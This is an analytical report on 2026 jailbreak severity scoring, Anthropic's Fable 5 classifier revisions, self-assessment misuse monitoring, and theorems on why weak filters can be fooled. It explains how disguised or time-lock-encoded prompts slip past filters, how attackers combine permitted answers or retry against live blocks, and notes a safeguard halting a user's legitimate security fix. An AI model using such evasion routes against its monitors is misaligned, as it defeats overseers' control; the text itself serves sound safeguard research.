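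| Axis | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Capability gain, $C$ | How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth, $B$ | How many different offensive tasks does the same technique work on? |
| Ease of weaponisation, $W$ | How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? |
| Discoverability, $D$ | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? |

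The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level, with one exception:

$$\text{provisional level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } C = 0 \\ g(C + B + W + D) & \text{if } C > 0 \end{cases}$$

The function $g$ converts totals to levels. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the other three scores don't matter. Assessors can't lower the provisional level, but they can raise it, for instance if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

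Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real and very serious vulnerability in logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. With invented scores of 4 for capability gain and 3 for the other axes together, the total would be 7, which would determine the level. A jailbreak that produced identical output today would have a capability gain of 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

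If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0 by this rule, even though the technique was simple and easy to discover. Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing its main product over that finding, so it had an interest in a scale that supports its side. The principle is still sound, because a filter can reduce harm only by withholding something that an attacker can't easily get elsewhere. Blocking anything else inconveniences users without reducing harm.

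The moving baseline can hide the combined risk from several models. If five companies release models with the same dangerous ability and weak filters, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what attackers can already get from the other four. Each company can then truthfully report a low score, even though attackers have gained a great deal from the five together. The scale is suited to deciding how urgently to repair one product, but a government can't use it to judge whether the whole industry's safeguards are good enough.

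The scale also leaves out how a fix would affect users. The fix for one jailbreak may go unnoticed, while the fix for another at the same level may block thousands of programmers. A developer using the scale to decide whether a fix is worthwhile would also need the missing false-positive rates.

While the model was still offline, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed different criteria from Anthropic's. In it, Ben Hayum proposes judging how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. Like Anthropic, he would give a low rating to abilities already available elsewhere. The bigger difference is that Hayum wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce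 each reported attack and try it on other companies' models before the government decides how to respond. In June, Anthropic did that comparison itself and published the results only after the order had taken its model offline.

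## Claude Fable 5's later changes: fewer biology blocks and more monitoring

On 7 August 2026, five weeks after Fable 5 came back from its suspension, Anthropic loosened the model's biology filter. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. In October, Anthropic described a new way of monitoring conversations after the model has answered, and in November it released Fable 5.2, which blocks fewer than half as many requests as the previous version. Anthropic has published much more about how these changes affected users than about how they affected attackers.

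### The August revision

Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In June, the filter sent a reporter for Understanding AI to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?" *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic defended the launch filter by saying that Fable 5 could give a weapon maker help they couldn't find anywhere else, and that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

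The revision let Fable 5 answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and course-level biology. Doctors and other healthcare workers could also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Opus 5, by then the fallback model for biology.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it reported 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks of all kinds across its products. In September, it wrote that the filter triggered 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the launch filter had caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on research, an 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave 150. An 85% cut in only the elementary ones would leave 235, a 76.5% drop overall, with no change for researchers.

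Neither description gives the rate itself. Anthropic had said that all of Fable 5's filters together triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. Even if biology had caused all of those triggers, an 85% cut would bring the share down to roughly 0.75%. The improvement for the average user therefore can't have been more than a few percentage points, but someone who mostly asks about health would have noticed it immediately.

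### A better classifier or a smaller margin

Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, describing benign uses in detail, and then retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised constitution. It says the new version is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Its diagram of the change also shows the blocking boundary moving closer to dual-use content, which reduces the safety margin.

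Some of the 85% may reflect neither. Anthropic had built the launch classifier to be very broad, so when it blocked a school question, it was often doing what the company had trained it to do. Narrower rules would reduce blocks even if the classifier followed them no more accurately.

A little outside evidence suggests that the launch classifier had room to improve. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested it in June and found that it blocked all the high-school biology questions but only 73% of the virology ones. A classifier that ranked requests well by danger would be unlikely to block more of the high-school questions at any threshold. But the test was small, and the gap could be due to chance.

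These invented figures show why a fall in fallbacks can't settle the question:

| | Launch classifier | Only the boundary moves | Only the classifier improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology requests blocked, out of 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Openly harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Disguised harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 95 | 75 | 95 |

Both changes cut blocks on harmless requests by 85% and still stop nearly everyone who asks openly for harmful content, but they differ on jailbreaks, shown in the last row. Anthropic reported a figure for the first row. For openly harmful content, it said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. The August post contains no jailbreak results.

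Under the launch rules, an attacker had to hide that a request was about biology at all. Under the new rules, it may be enough to disguise the request as a medical or classroom question, which is probably easier. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, but that disguise still fails because the filter blocks ordinary research too.

Anthropic ran bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September, a period that includes the revision, so people may well have attacked the revised classifier. Anthropic reported from these bounties that an automated attacker did at least as well as the best human submissions. That result compares attackers, so it doesn't show whether the August classifier was easier to break than the June one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which kept Fable 5's biology safeguards,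 has a section on the robustness of the cybersecurity safeguards but no equivalent section for biology.

The published evidence indicates a large gain for people with everyday questions, and Anthropic's diagram shows that the company gave up some of its safety margin. It is unknown whether this reduced protection, or by how much.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

Anthropic's other way to reduce the damage from a missed attack is to look for it afterwards. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with a compact assessment, which covers:

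- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm;
- how urgently a person should review it;
- whether Claude refused;
- the reason for the assessment, in one sentence.

The user doesn't see any of this, and the model doesn't read it on the next turn. It also adds little computing, because the server reuses the calculations the model made while reading the conversation, whereas a separate classifier has to read the whole conversation from the start. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra computing at under 2% on real traffic.

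According to the same report, Anthropic trained Claude to do this by first having a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and write example assessments for Claude to imitate. This training counted only errors in the assessment, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to imitate the harmful requests or the answers. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for correct formatting, for identifying violations and refusals, for choosing the right category and subcategory, and for giving a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

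The method worked much better on larger models. In a test of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the method still caught nearly as large a share of violations in those categories. This is useful in a monitor because nobody can write training examples for a kind of misuse they haven't thought of.

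### What the 78% is measured against

With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. Among those that the classifier rated as high-priority, it flagged 94%. The stronger classifier is a language model working from a written prompt. Anthropic used it as the reference because people can't read and label enough conversations, but it makes mistakes too. Let $F$ be the conversations that self-assessment flags, $R$ those that the reference flags and $H$ those that are really harmful. The published figure is

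$$\frac{|F \cap R|}{|R|} = 0.78$$

while the share of harmful conversations caught is $|F \cap H| / |H|$, which nobody has measured.

Self-assessment's measured detection rate can differ widely from the share of real misuse it catches. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the reference flags 900 of them along with 300 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 1,200, or 936. In the worst case, the 936 include all 300 harmless conversations and only 636 harmful ones, and self-assessment also misses the 100 harmful conversations that the reference missed, so it catches 63.6% of the real misuse. In the best case, the 936 include all 900 harmful conversations, and self-assessment also flags the other 100, so it catches 100%. The published figures would count those 100 as false positives.

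The reference and the self-assessment may also share blind spots. Claude learned to assess conversations from another Claude model. If the reference is also a Claude model, agreement between the two assessments partly measures how similar the models are.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reference. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and that Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude's coding tool to automate investment scams. These cases show that the monitor helps, but not how much misuse it still misses.

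### Why a 1% error rate can be acceptable

On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms a day. If each one blocked an answer, 10,000 people would lose legitimate help. A review system instead adds each false alarm to a list without interrupting the user.

Nobody could read the whole list, because 10,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 333 hours. Anthropic therefore uses the priority scores and groups the flags by organisation every night. It sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team.

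Grouping removes most random errors. If an honest account has 20 conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^k \, 0.99^{20-k} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. An account with five harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of a flag, would reach three flags about 93% of the time. (The cut-off of three is only an illustration.) This is the same advantage that the UK AI Security Institute saw in looking for patterns across many requests.

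But one user's false flags are likely to be correlated. A virologist often asks about viruses, so a monitor that misjudges one of her conversations will probably misjudge others. Grouping flags by account would then move hers towards the top of the list. Monitoring is still much better for her than a block because she gets her answers, but a human reviewer may read them.

Self-assessment would also make a poor live filter against attackers. When Anthropic tested it that way, 凤凰网 reports, their success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see which attempt triggered a live block, so they can change the request and try again, but they don't get that information when the flag is hidden.

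O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model to report a conversation in which someone may have just fooled it. A separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but it isn't the model that the jailbreak fooled. The drop from 79% to 54% is consistent with this objection, though repeated attempts could explain much of it. The objection would be decisive if Anthropic had replaced its other filters, but it has kept them, and O'Shei also expects companies to use both kinds of check.

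### What monitoring costs

Because the review comes after the answer, it works better against a weapons project that takes weeks, which a nightly review has many chances to interrupt, than against fraud, where each message can do harm on its own. Misuse can also reach a large scale before anyone acts, as it did with the customer who had 100,000 violations, although Claude may have refused some of those requests.

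Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* still lists the 30-day storage rule from June as the default for Fable models. This is a serious drawback for companies that handle medical records or unpublished inventions, even if nobody at Anthropic opens the files. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises the further concern that a government may be able to see the data once it exists.

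Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-controlled storage system it developed with more than 100 customers. The automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects privacy but makes the review somewhat less independent, because a company would normally be judging its own employees' misuse.

The system still wasn't available when Fable 5.2 came out, so eligible customers kept their temporary exemption from data retention. Anthropic can't search for patterns in conversations it hasn't stored, so an attacker who got into one of those customers' accounts would be harder to find.

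The safeguards also burden people who ask for fewer restrictions. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved users more permissive safeguards. In the ./techtipsy blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (19 November 2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security weaknesses in his own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work.

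He didn't apply for verification. He said applicants must wait several business days, send an identity card or passport, and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, an openly available model, to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the repair.

This is one angry customer's story, and he doesn't say which Claude model he used. Still, the block delayed a repair, and an attacker could get the same help from GLM. If he is right about the conditions, a company that needs both confidentiality and help with security has to choose between them. Verification also takes days, but a newly discovered flaw may need fixing within hours.

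### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, the same arrangement as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit generation, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it does so less often. In Anthropic's early testing across its chat, coding and office products, blocks fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%.

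If those two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, the three percentages show how the blocks were divided. Let $w$ be the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity:

$$60w + 40(1 - w) = 55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 0.75$$

Cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of the blocks before Fable 5.2 and accounts for about two-thirds under it. These shares are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

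| Change | Biology | Cybersecurity | What Anthropic reported about attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August revision of Fable 5 | About 85% fewer fallbacks than at launch | Not part of the revision | The classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content |
| Fable 5.1, September | Same safeguards as the revised Fable 5 | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session than Fable 5 | No critical-severity jailbreak found in internal and outside tests of the cybersecurity safeguards |
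| Fable 5.2, November | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's |

Multiplying the shares of blocks left after each step gives a rough idea of the change since June. Biology blocks would be down to $0.15 \times 0.6 = 9\%$ of their original level and cybersecurity blocks to $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. Anthropic measured each step on different products and in different units, so the true figures could be well above or below these. Part of the September reduction came from allowing searches for software flaws.

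The claim "as robust as Fable 5.1" matters most for attackers. If it is right, Anthropic removed more than half the blocks without weakening security, which a better classifier could do. But the claim is only as strong as the tests behind it. For example, if the tests found no critical jailbreak in either version, one version could still take much longer to break than the other.

When the filter interrupts a programmer by mistake, the loss in capability is now larger than before. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did in June, but Fable itself has improved a great deal since then. Its score on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, rose from 32.4% to 49.1% between versions 5.1 and 5.2 alone.

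Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing their scores directly measures how the stricter safeguards affect answers. On scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That 0.7-point gap is far smaller than the standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points that Anthropic reported for the same test in September. The gap on a coding test in September was larger, with Fable 5.1 at 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 at 60.9%. Anthropic's results table for the new release gives scores for Mythos but not Fable on cybersecurity and protein design, where the filters should matter most.

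Access to the less restricted model has widened. In September, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through both verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Companies on its Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. Engineers can use this product to have the strongest model check their company's code, but not to ask it for anything else. For routine defensive work, limiting the task this way may be more useful than judging the intent behind each request.

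## A mathematical limit on filters weaker than the model

Anthropic reduced its filters' unnecessary blocks several times in 2026, but such improvements can't make every kind of filter perfect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter can stop every attack without ever blocking a legitimate request if it has much less computing power than the model and reads only the prompts. A prompt can take a lot of work to understand, so a powerful model may find a harmful request in text that looks innocent to a weaker filter.

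### The setting and the assumption

The team, which includes Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, considered a model that answers some harmful requests and a separate filter that reads each prompt first. The filter's designers can test the model with prompts, but they can't see its internal workings. The filter has to accept nearly all ordinary prompts, because otherwise it could stop every attack by rejecting everything.

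Developers want filters to be cheap and fast, which is one reason to assume that a filter is weaker than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues also argue that a filter as capable as the model would be pointless, because a developer could use it in the model's place and would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996 that seals a message for a set amount of computing time. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but everybody else needs a long series of steps to open it. Each step uses the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. If the model has time to open the puzzle and the filter doesn't, only the model can read the message. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but haven't proved it. A large quantum computer could break the original version, though a newer one relies on a problem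 that may withstand quantum computers.

### The theorem on prompts

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, give a precise version of the theorem. Let $M$ be a model and $G$ a source of varied, ordinary prompts. For every such $M$ and $G$, there exist a modified model $M'$ and a source of disguised prompts $G'$ such that:

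- when $G'$ disguises a harmful request, $M'$ answers it almost exactly as $M$ would answer the plain request;
- $M'$ answers ordinary prompts from $G$ as $M$ does, with rare exceptions;
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the disguised prompts from the ordinary ones much better than by guessing.

The last condition ties the filter's two error rates together. For every filter within the computing limit,

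$$\text{share of disguised prompts blocked} - \text{share of ordinary prompts blocked} \le \delta$$

The first share is the true-positive rate for this attack, the second is the false-positive rate, and $\delta$ is a small number. If $\delta$ is 0.1%, a filter that blocks 0.05% of ordinary prompts can stop at most 0.15% of the disguised ones. To stop 95% of the disguised prompts, a filter would have to block at least 94.9% of ordinary ones. Training a better classifier wouldn't help, because the bound applies to every filter that weak.

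The 2025 paper also covers stronger filters and filters that rewrite prompts, under different assumptions. In the table, "efficient" means that a filter's running time grows no faster than a polynomial, and a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| What the filter does | Filters covered | Main assumption | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Has a hidden mode that any user can trigger |
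| Reads prompts | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist | Shares a secret with the attacker |
| Reads prompts | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists | Publishes a key that the attacker uses |
| Reads prompts and answers | All efficient filters, even slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Writes answers whose harm is very hard to detect |
| Rewrites prompts | Efficient filters limited to certain edits | A hidden watermark can survive those edits | Has a hidden mode |

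### Whether it applies to real models

The theorem shows that any model can be modified so that no weak filter can protect it. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that this doesn't show that the original model has the weakness. The modified model has a special mode in which it solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden request, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such a mode.

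The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), replies that an outside body can't inspect a company's model, so it would need a filter that works for every possible model. This is a good argument against relying on an outside filter to make an untrusted model safe. It applies less to Anthropic and OpenAI, which trained the models their filters guard.

The team had also argued in 2025 that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. The team found in small experiments that much simpler disguises can already get harmful requests past weak filters, and other researchers found the same in tests of commercial chatbots. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover those disguises, so a better filter could learn to recognise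 them.

In the theorem, a filter is "much faster" than the model if it takes far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $t$ is the number of steps the model takes and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $t = 10^{12}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is a million steps, or a millionth of what the model uses. A filter with 1% of the model's steps would have ten billion, which is far above this limit, so the theorem would not cover it.

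Anthropic estimated that the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system would add about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4, so the theorem may not cover a filter of that size. The comparison is rough because the theorem is about the number of sequential steps, while the 1% measures total computation. A model that reasons for several minutes can run far more sequential steps than a filter that must decide quickly.

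Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources invested in safety "must match or exceed" those invested in capability. This goes further than their proof, which shows that a filter with far less computing power than the model can fail, but not how much power it would need. Even matching the model's computing power might not be enough, since Marinov and Fitzgerald note that attackers could still design prompts to fool such a filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that there will seemingly always be a way through "no matter what walls you build", but the theorems support this only for certain protections on certain models.

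### The theorem on answers

In the proof about prompts, the modified model replies to the hidden request with a plainly harmful answer, so a filter that reads answers could still catch that answer. The theorem on output filters covers this case, but it needs a stronger assumption about harm. For every model, there exist a modified model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful answers from the original's harmless ones.

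The measure of harm represents what eventually happens in the world, and evaluating it may take far more computing power than the model or the filter has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem in a general framework for AI security, likewise keeps the measure of harm separate from the filter.

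The theorem doesn't apply if harm is easy to recognise, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes how a filter that can test every answer for harm can replace each harmful one with a known safe reply and leave the rest unchanged.

Weapons instructions probably fall between these cases. An amateur must be able to read them to use them, so decoding them can't require an infeasible amount of computing. But a user could spend hours decoding an answer that a live filter had to judge in a fraction of a second. Offline review reduces that advantage, but it happens after the user has received the answer.

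### Harm from answers that are each permissible

A filter can classify every answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can collect permissible answers in separate conversations and combine them.

Suppose a harmful result requires pieces A, B and C, each of which also has ordinary uses. A service has 100,000 honest users, and on a typical day 1,000 ask for A, 1,000 for B and 1,000 for C. One attacker asks for all three. If the filter blocks C, it stops the attacker but also turns away 1,000 honest users.

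Flagging accounts that ask for all three works much better. If honest users' requests are independent, the expected number who ask for all three in a day is $100{,}000 \times 0.01^3 = 0.1$, so a flagged account usually belongs to the attacker. In practice, some specialists would still be flagged by mistake, and the attacker could split the requests across several accounts.

The attacker also has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that supplies single letters. Any forbidden text can be assembled from letters, but only by someone who already knows the text. Combining answers is therefore easier for an expert than for an amateur, unless the model also explains the overall plan.

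A later paper measures how much an attacker learns from a whole set of answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the conversations, $q$, and after them, $p$:

$$\text{leakage} = p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

With natural logarithms, a rise in confidence from 25% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.15. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is proportionally larger but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still barely knows the answer. In one comparison on biology questions, average leakage was 0.59 for a small attacking model that collected permitted answers and 0.28 for a standard automated jailbreak.

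Glukhov and colleagues proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on this leakage must make the model less useful, because it has to withhold information from everyone, including honest users who need some of it. One of their defences returns an empty answer at random, more often when the full answer could reveal more. This theorem is closer to the everyday problem of dual use than Ball and colleagues' proof is, because it doesn't rely on a hidden mode or cryptography.

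Permitted answers can also help train another model in restricted skills, as Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*.

### Filters that look inside the model

Ball and colleagues' theorems cover filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. They therefore don't cover linear probes, which read the model's activations, or self-assessment, in which the model judges its own conversation. Once a model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may reveal a meaning that an outside filter missed.

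Nobody has proved that such methods always work. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites proofs that inspecting a model's internals can also fail, but these assume that somebody deliberately built the model to defeat inspection, so they may not apply to ordinary training. The paper hypothesises that safety training can unintentionally have a similar effect, and tests this on one purpose-built task.

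Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed another kind of guard, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Ball and colleagues object that it would have to be as capable as the model it guards, which would leave little reason to use the untrusted model. But a system that only explains and predicts might judge a plan well and still be unable to carry it out, so the untrusted model could remain useful.

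### Other theorems from 2026

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. It gives a computer-checked proof that no such program can make every result safe while also giving similar prompts similar rewrites and leaving safe prompts unchanged.

For example, suppose each prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.7 count as safe. The program leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.69, 0.699 and 0.6999. Since similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.7 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe. This one miss may do little harm, but under further assumptions about how steeply the danger rises, a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers that block requests, because a classifier can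 block one prompt and allow another that is almost identical.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit on filters that holds even with unlimited computing time. If a model could produce any finite text, a perfect filter for it exists only if the rules are decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a given text breaks them. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on every program that would ever perform a harmful action is not. When the rules are undecidable, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

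The effect on users may be small, because those texts may be ones that nobody ever asks for. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing permitted. They also note that a perfect filter exists whenever answers have a maximum length, as they do in real products. In both cases, however, no general method can produce the filter for every set of rules.

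A filter with a low average error doesn't protect against someone who looks for its errors. If a share $\alpha$ of uses are attacks, a share $\sigma$ of those succeed and each success does at least $\lambda$ of damage, the expected damage per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. With one attack in 100,000 uses, a 1% success rate and at least $10 million of damage per success, the expected damage is at least $1 per use, however rarely the filter fails on ordinary traffic.

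A monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions on an AI agent without blocking anything else if it sees every action the agent is about to take and can stop each one. This doesn't help when the text itself is harmful.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a similar limit by experiment in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. As they gave their filters more computing power, the measured rate of harmful answers fell but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a fundamental limit. They counted harm by searching for keywords, so harmless answers containing those words could produce the same plateau. One of their filters also had to pick the least risky of several answers, so it couldn't avoid harm when all of them were harmful.

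*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Ball and colleagues in a broader argument that nobody can fully solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and colleagues' theorems support only a small part of that argument, because they do not show whether training could make the model itself safe.

### Refusing whatever the filter cannot read

A filter can avoid being fooled by refusing everything it can't interpret. How many legitimate users this affects depends on what disguised text looks like. If it looks strange, the filter can refuse strange text, which mostly affects people who work with encoded data or unusual languages.

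The disguised prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof look ordinary, so the filter could block them only by refusing ordinary prompts too. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that check only the model's answers. If a model can write in any code that its user can read and the filter can't decode, every harmless text could be a coded version of a forbidden one. A filter that must block all such versions has to allow everything or nothing. The result doesn't apply to a classifier that also checks the user's instructions.

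Developers could also restrict users to a fixed list of approved prompts and answers. Such a model, which Glukhov and colleagues compare to a large lookup table, could be very safe but would lose most of its usefulness.

The remaining option is to use a more powerful filter. A cascade wouldn't keep this affordable, because its first stage couldn't identify which ordinary-looking prompts to pass on, so the larger classifier would have to process everything. If that classifier needed as much computing as the model, it would roughly double the cost of each answer, and the extra safety would mean higher prices or longer waits for legitimate users instead of refusals.

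## What a claim of no trade-off would have to show

The impossibility proofs do not rule out a particular filter that stops attacks on a particular model with almost no loss of helpfulness to users. A developer who claims to have built one needs evidence about both attackers and users. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the result supports. An experiment that supports a claim of no trade-off is unusually demanding because it has to show that the loss is absent or very small.

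### The same system in both tests

The tests of jailbreak resistance and helpfulness have to use the same model, with the same filters, rules and thresholds. Otherwise a developer can credit one system with the robustness of a strict filter and the refusal rate of a lenient one. Readers of Anthropic's first paper could easily do this by accident. Testers should therefore freeze the whole system before either test begins.

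*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives an example of how testing only attacks can make models look about equally good when they are not. It tested four models on requests written in an encoded form. Their scores on the harmful requests were within 0.08 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but their scores on the harmless ones spread over two-thirds of the scale.

Testing each safeguard separately isn't enough either. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards together on small, older open models in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They predicted from the results for each safeguard alone that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. No company would run a chat service that strict, but the gap is a good reason to measure the complete product.

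An unguarded version of the model should take both tests too. On harmless requests, comparing the two versions shows which failures the safeguards caused and which the model would have made anyway. On harmful requests, the unguarded version's results show whether the model could have done the task at all. SecureBio, for example, could draw only limited conclusions about a pre-release model's ability because the model refused so many biology tasks.

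To compare a model with and without a separate filter, the developer can switch the filter off. Trained refusals can't be switched off, so the developer has to train a second model that differs only in its safety training, as OpenAI did for its experiment on safe completions. Outsiders usually can't do this. The comparison should also include answer quality, waiting time and price, since a safeguard can make any of these worse even if it causes no refusals.

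### Forbidden tasks and attackers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) points out that rules requiring an evaluation often let the developer choose the prompts, the grader, the threshold and what to report. It recommends that developers specify these in advance. For a filter, this means listing the forbidden tasks before anyone attacks the filter. If the developer later allows one of those tasks, readers should be able to see that refusals fell because the rules changed, not because the classifier improved.

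The grader also needs checking. Timm and colleagues used a fixed set of 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains, and compared their automated grader with human labels on 600 answers. In biology, the grader missed 33% of the answers people judged to be successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% the team required for a universal jailbreak. The team says the errors don't affect its comparison between models, which is plausible, but they matter a great deal for a claim that no universal jailbreak exists.

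The attackers have to adapt to the defence, and the developer should publish what they could see, how long they worked and how much they could spend. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them a bonus for getting further, and replace those who do much worse than the others. None of the contractors should own shares in the company, because a failed attack could help it release a product. They should have at least the resources of the people the safeguards are meant to stop, including any jailbreaks already for sale.

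Account bans complicate such a test because a banned attacker stops producing data. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling attackers when they would have lost an account and letting them continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the attackers' totals.

A claim of no trade-off would have to rest on tests against more than one kind of attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the best single safeguard let through 3% of attacks from one automated method, but 19% from a different method with a thirtieth of the search budget.

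### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

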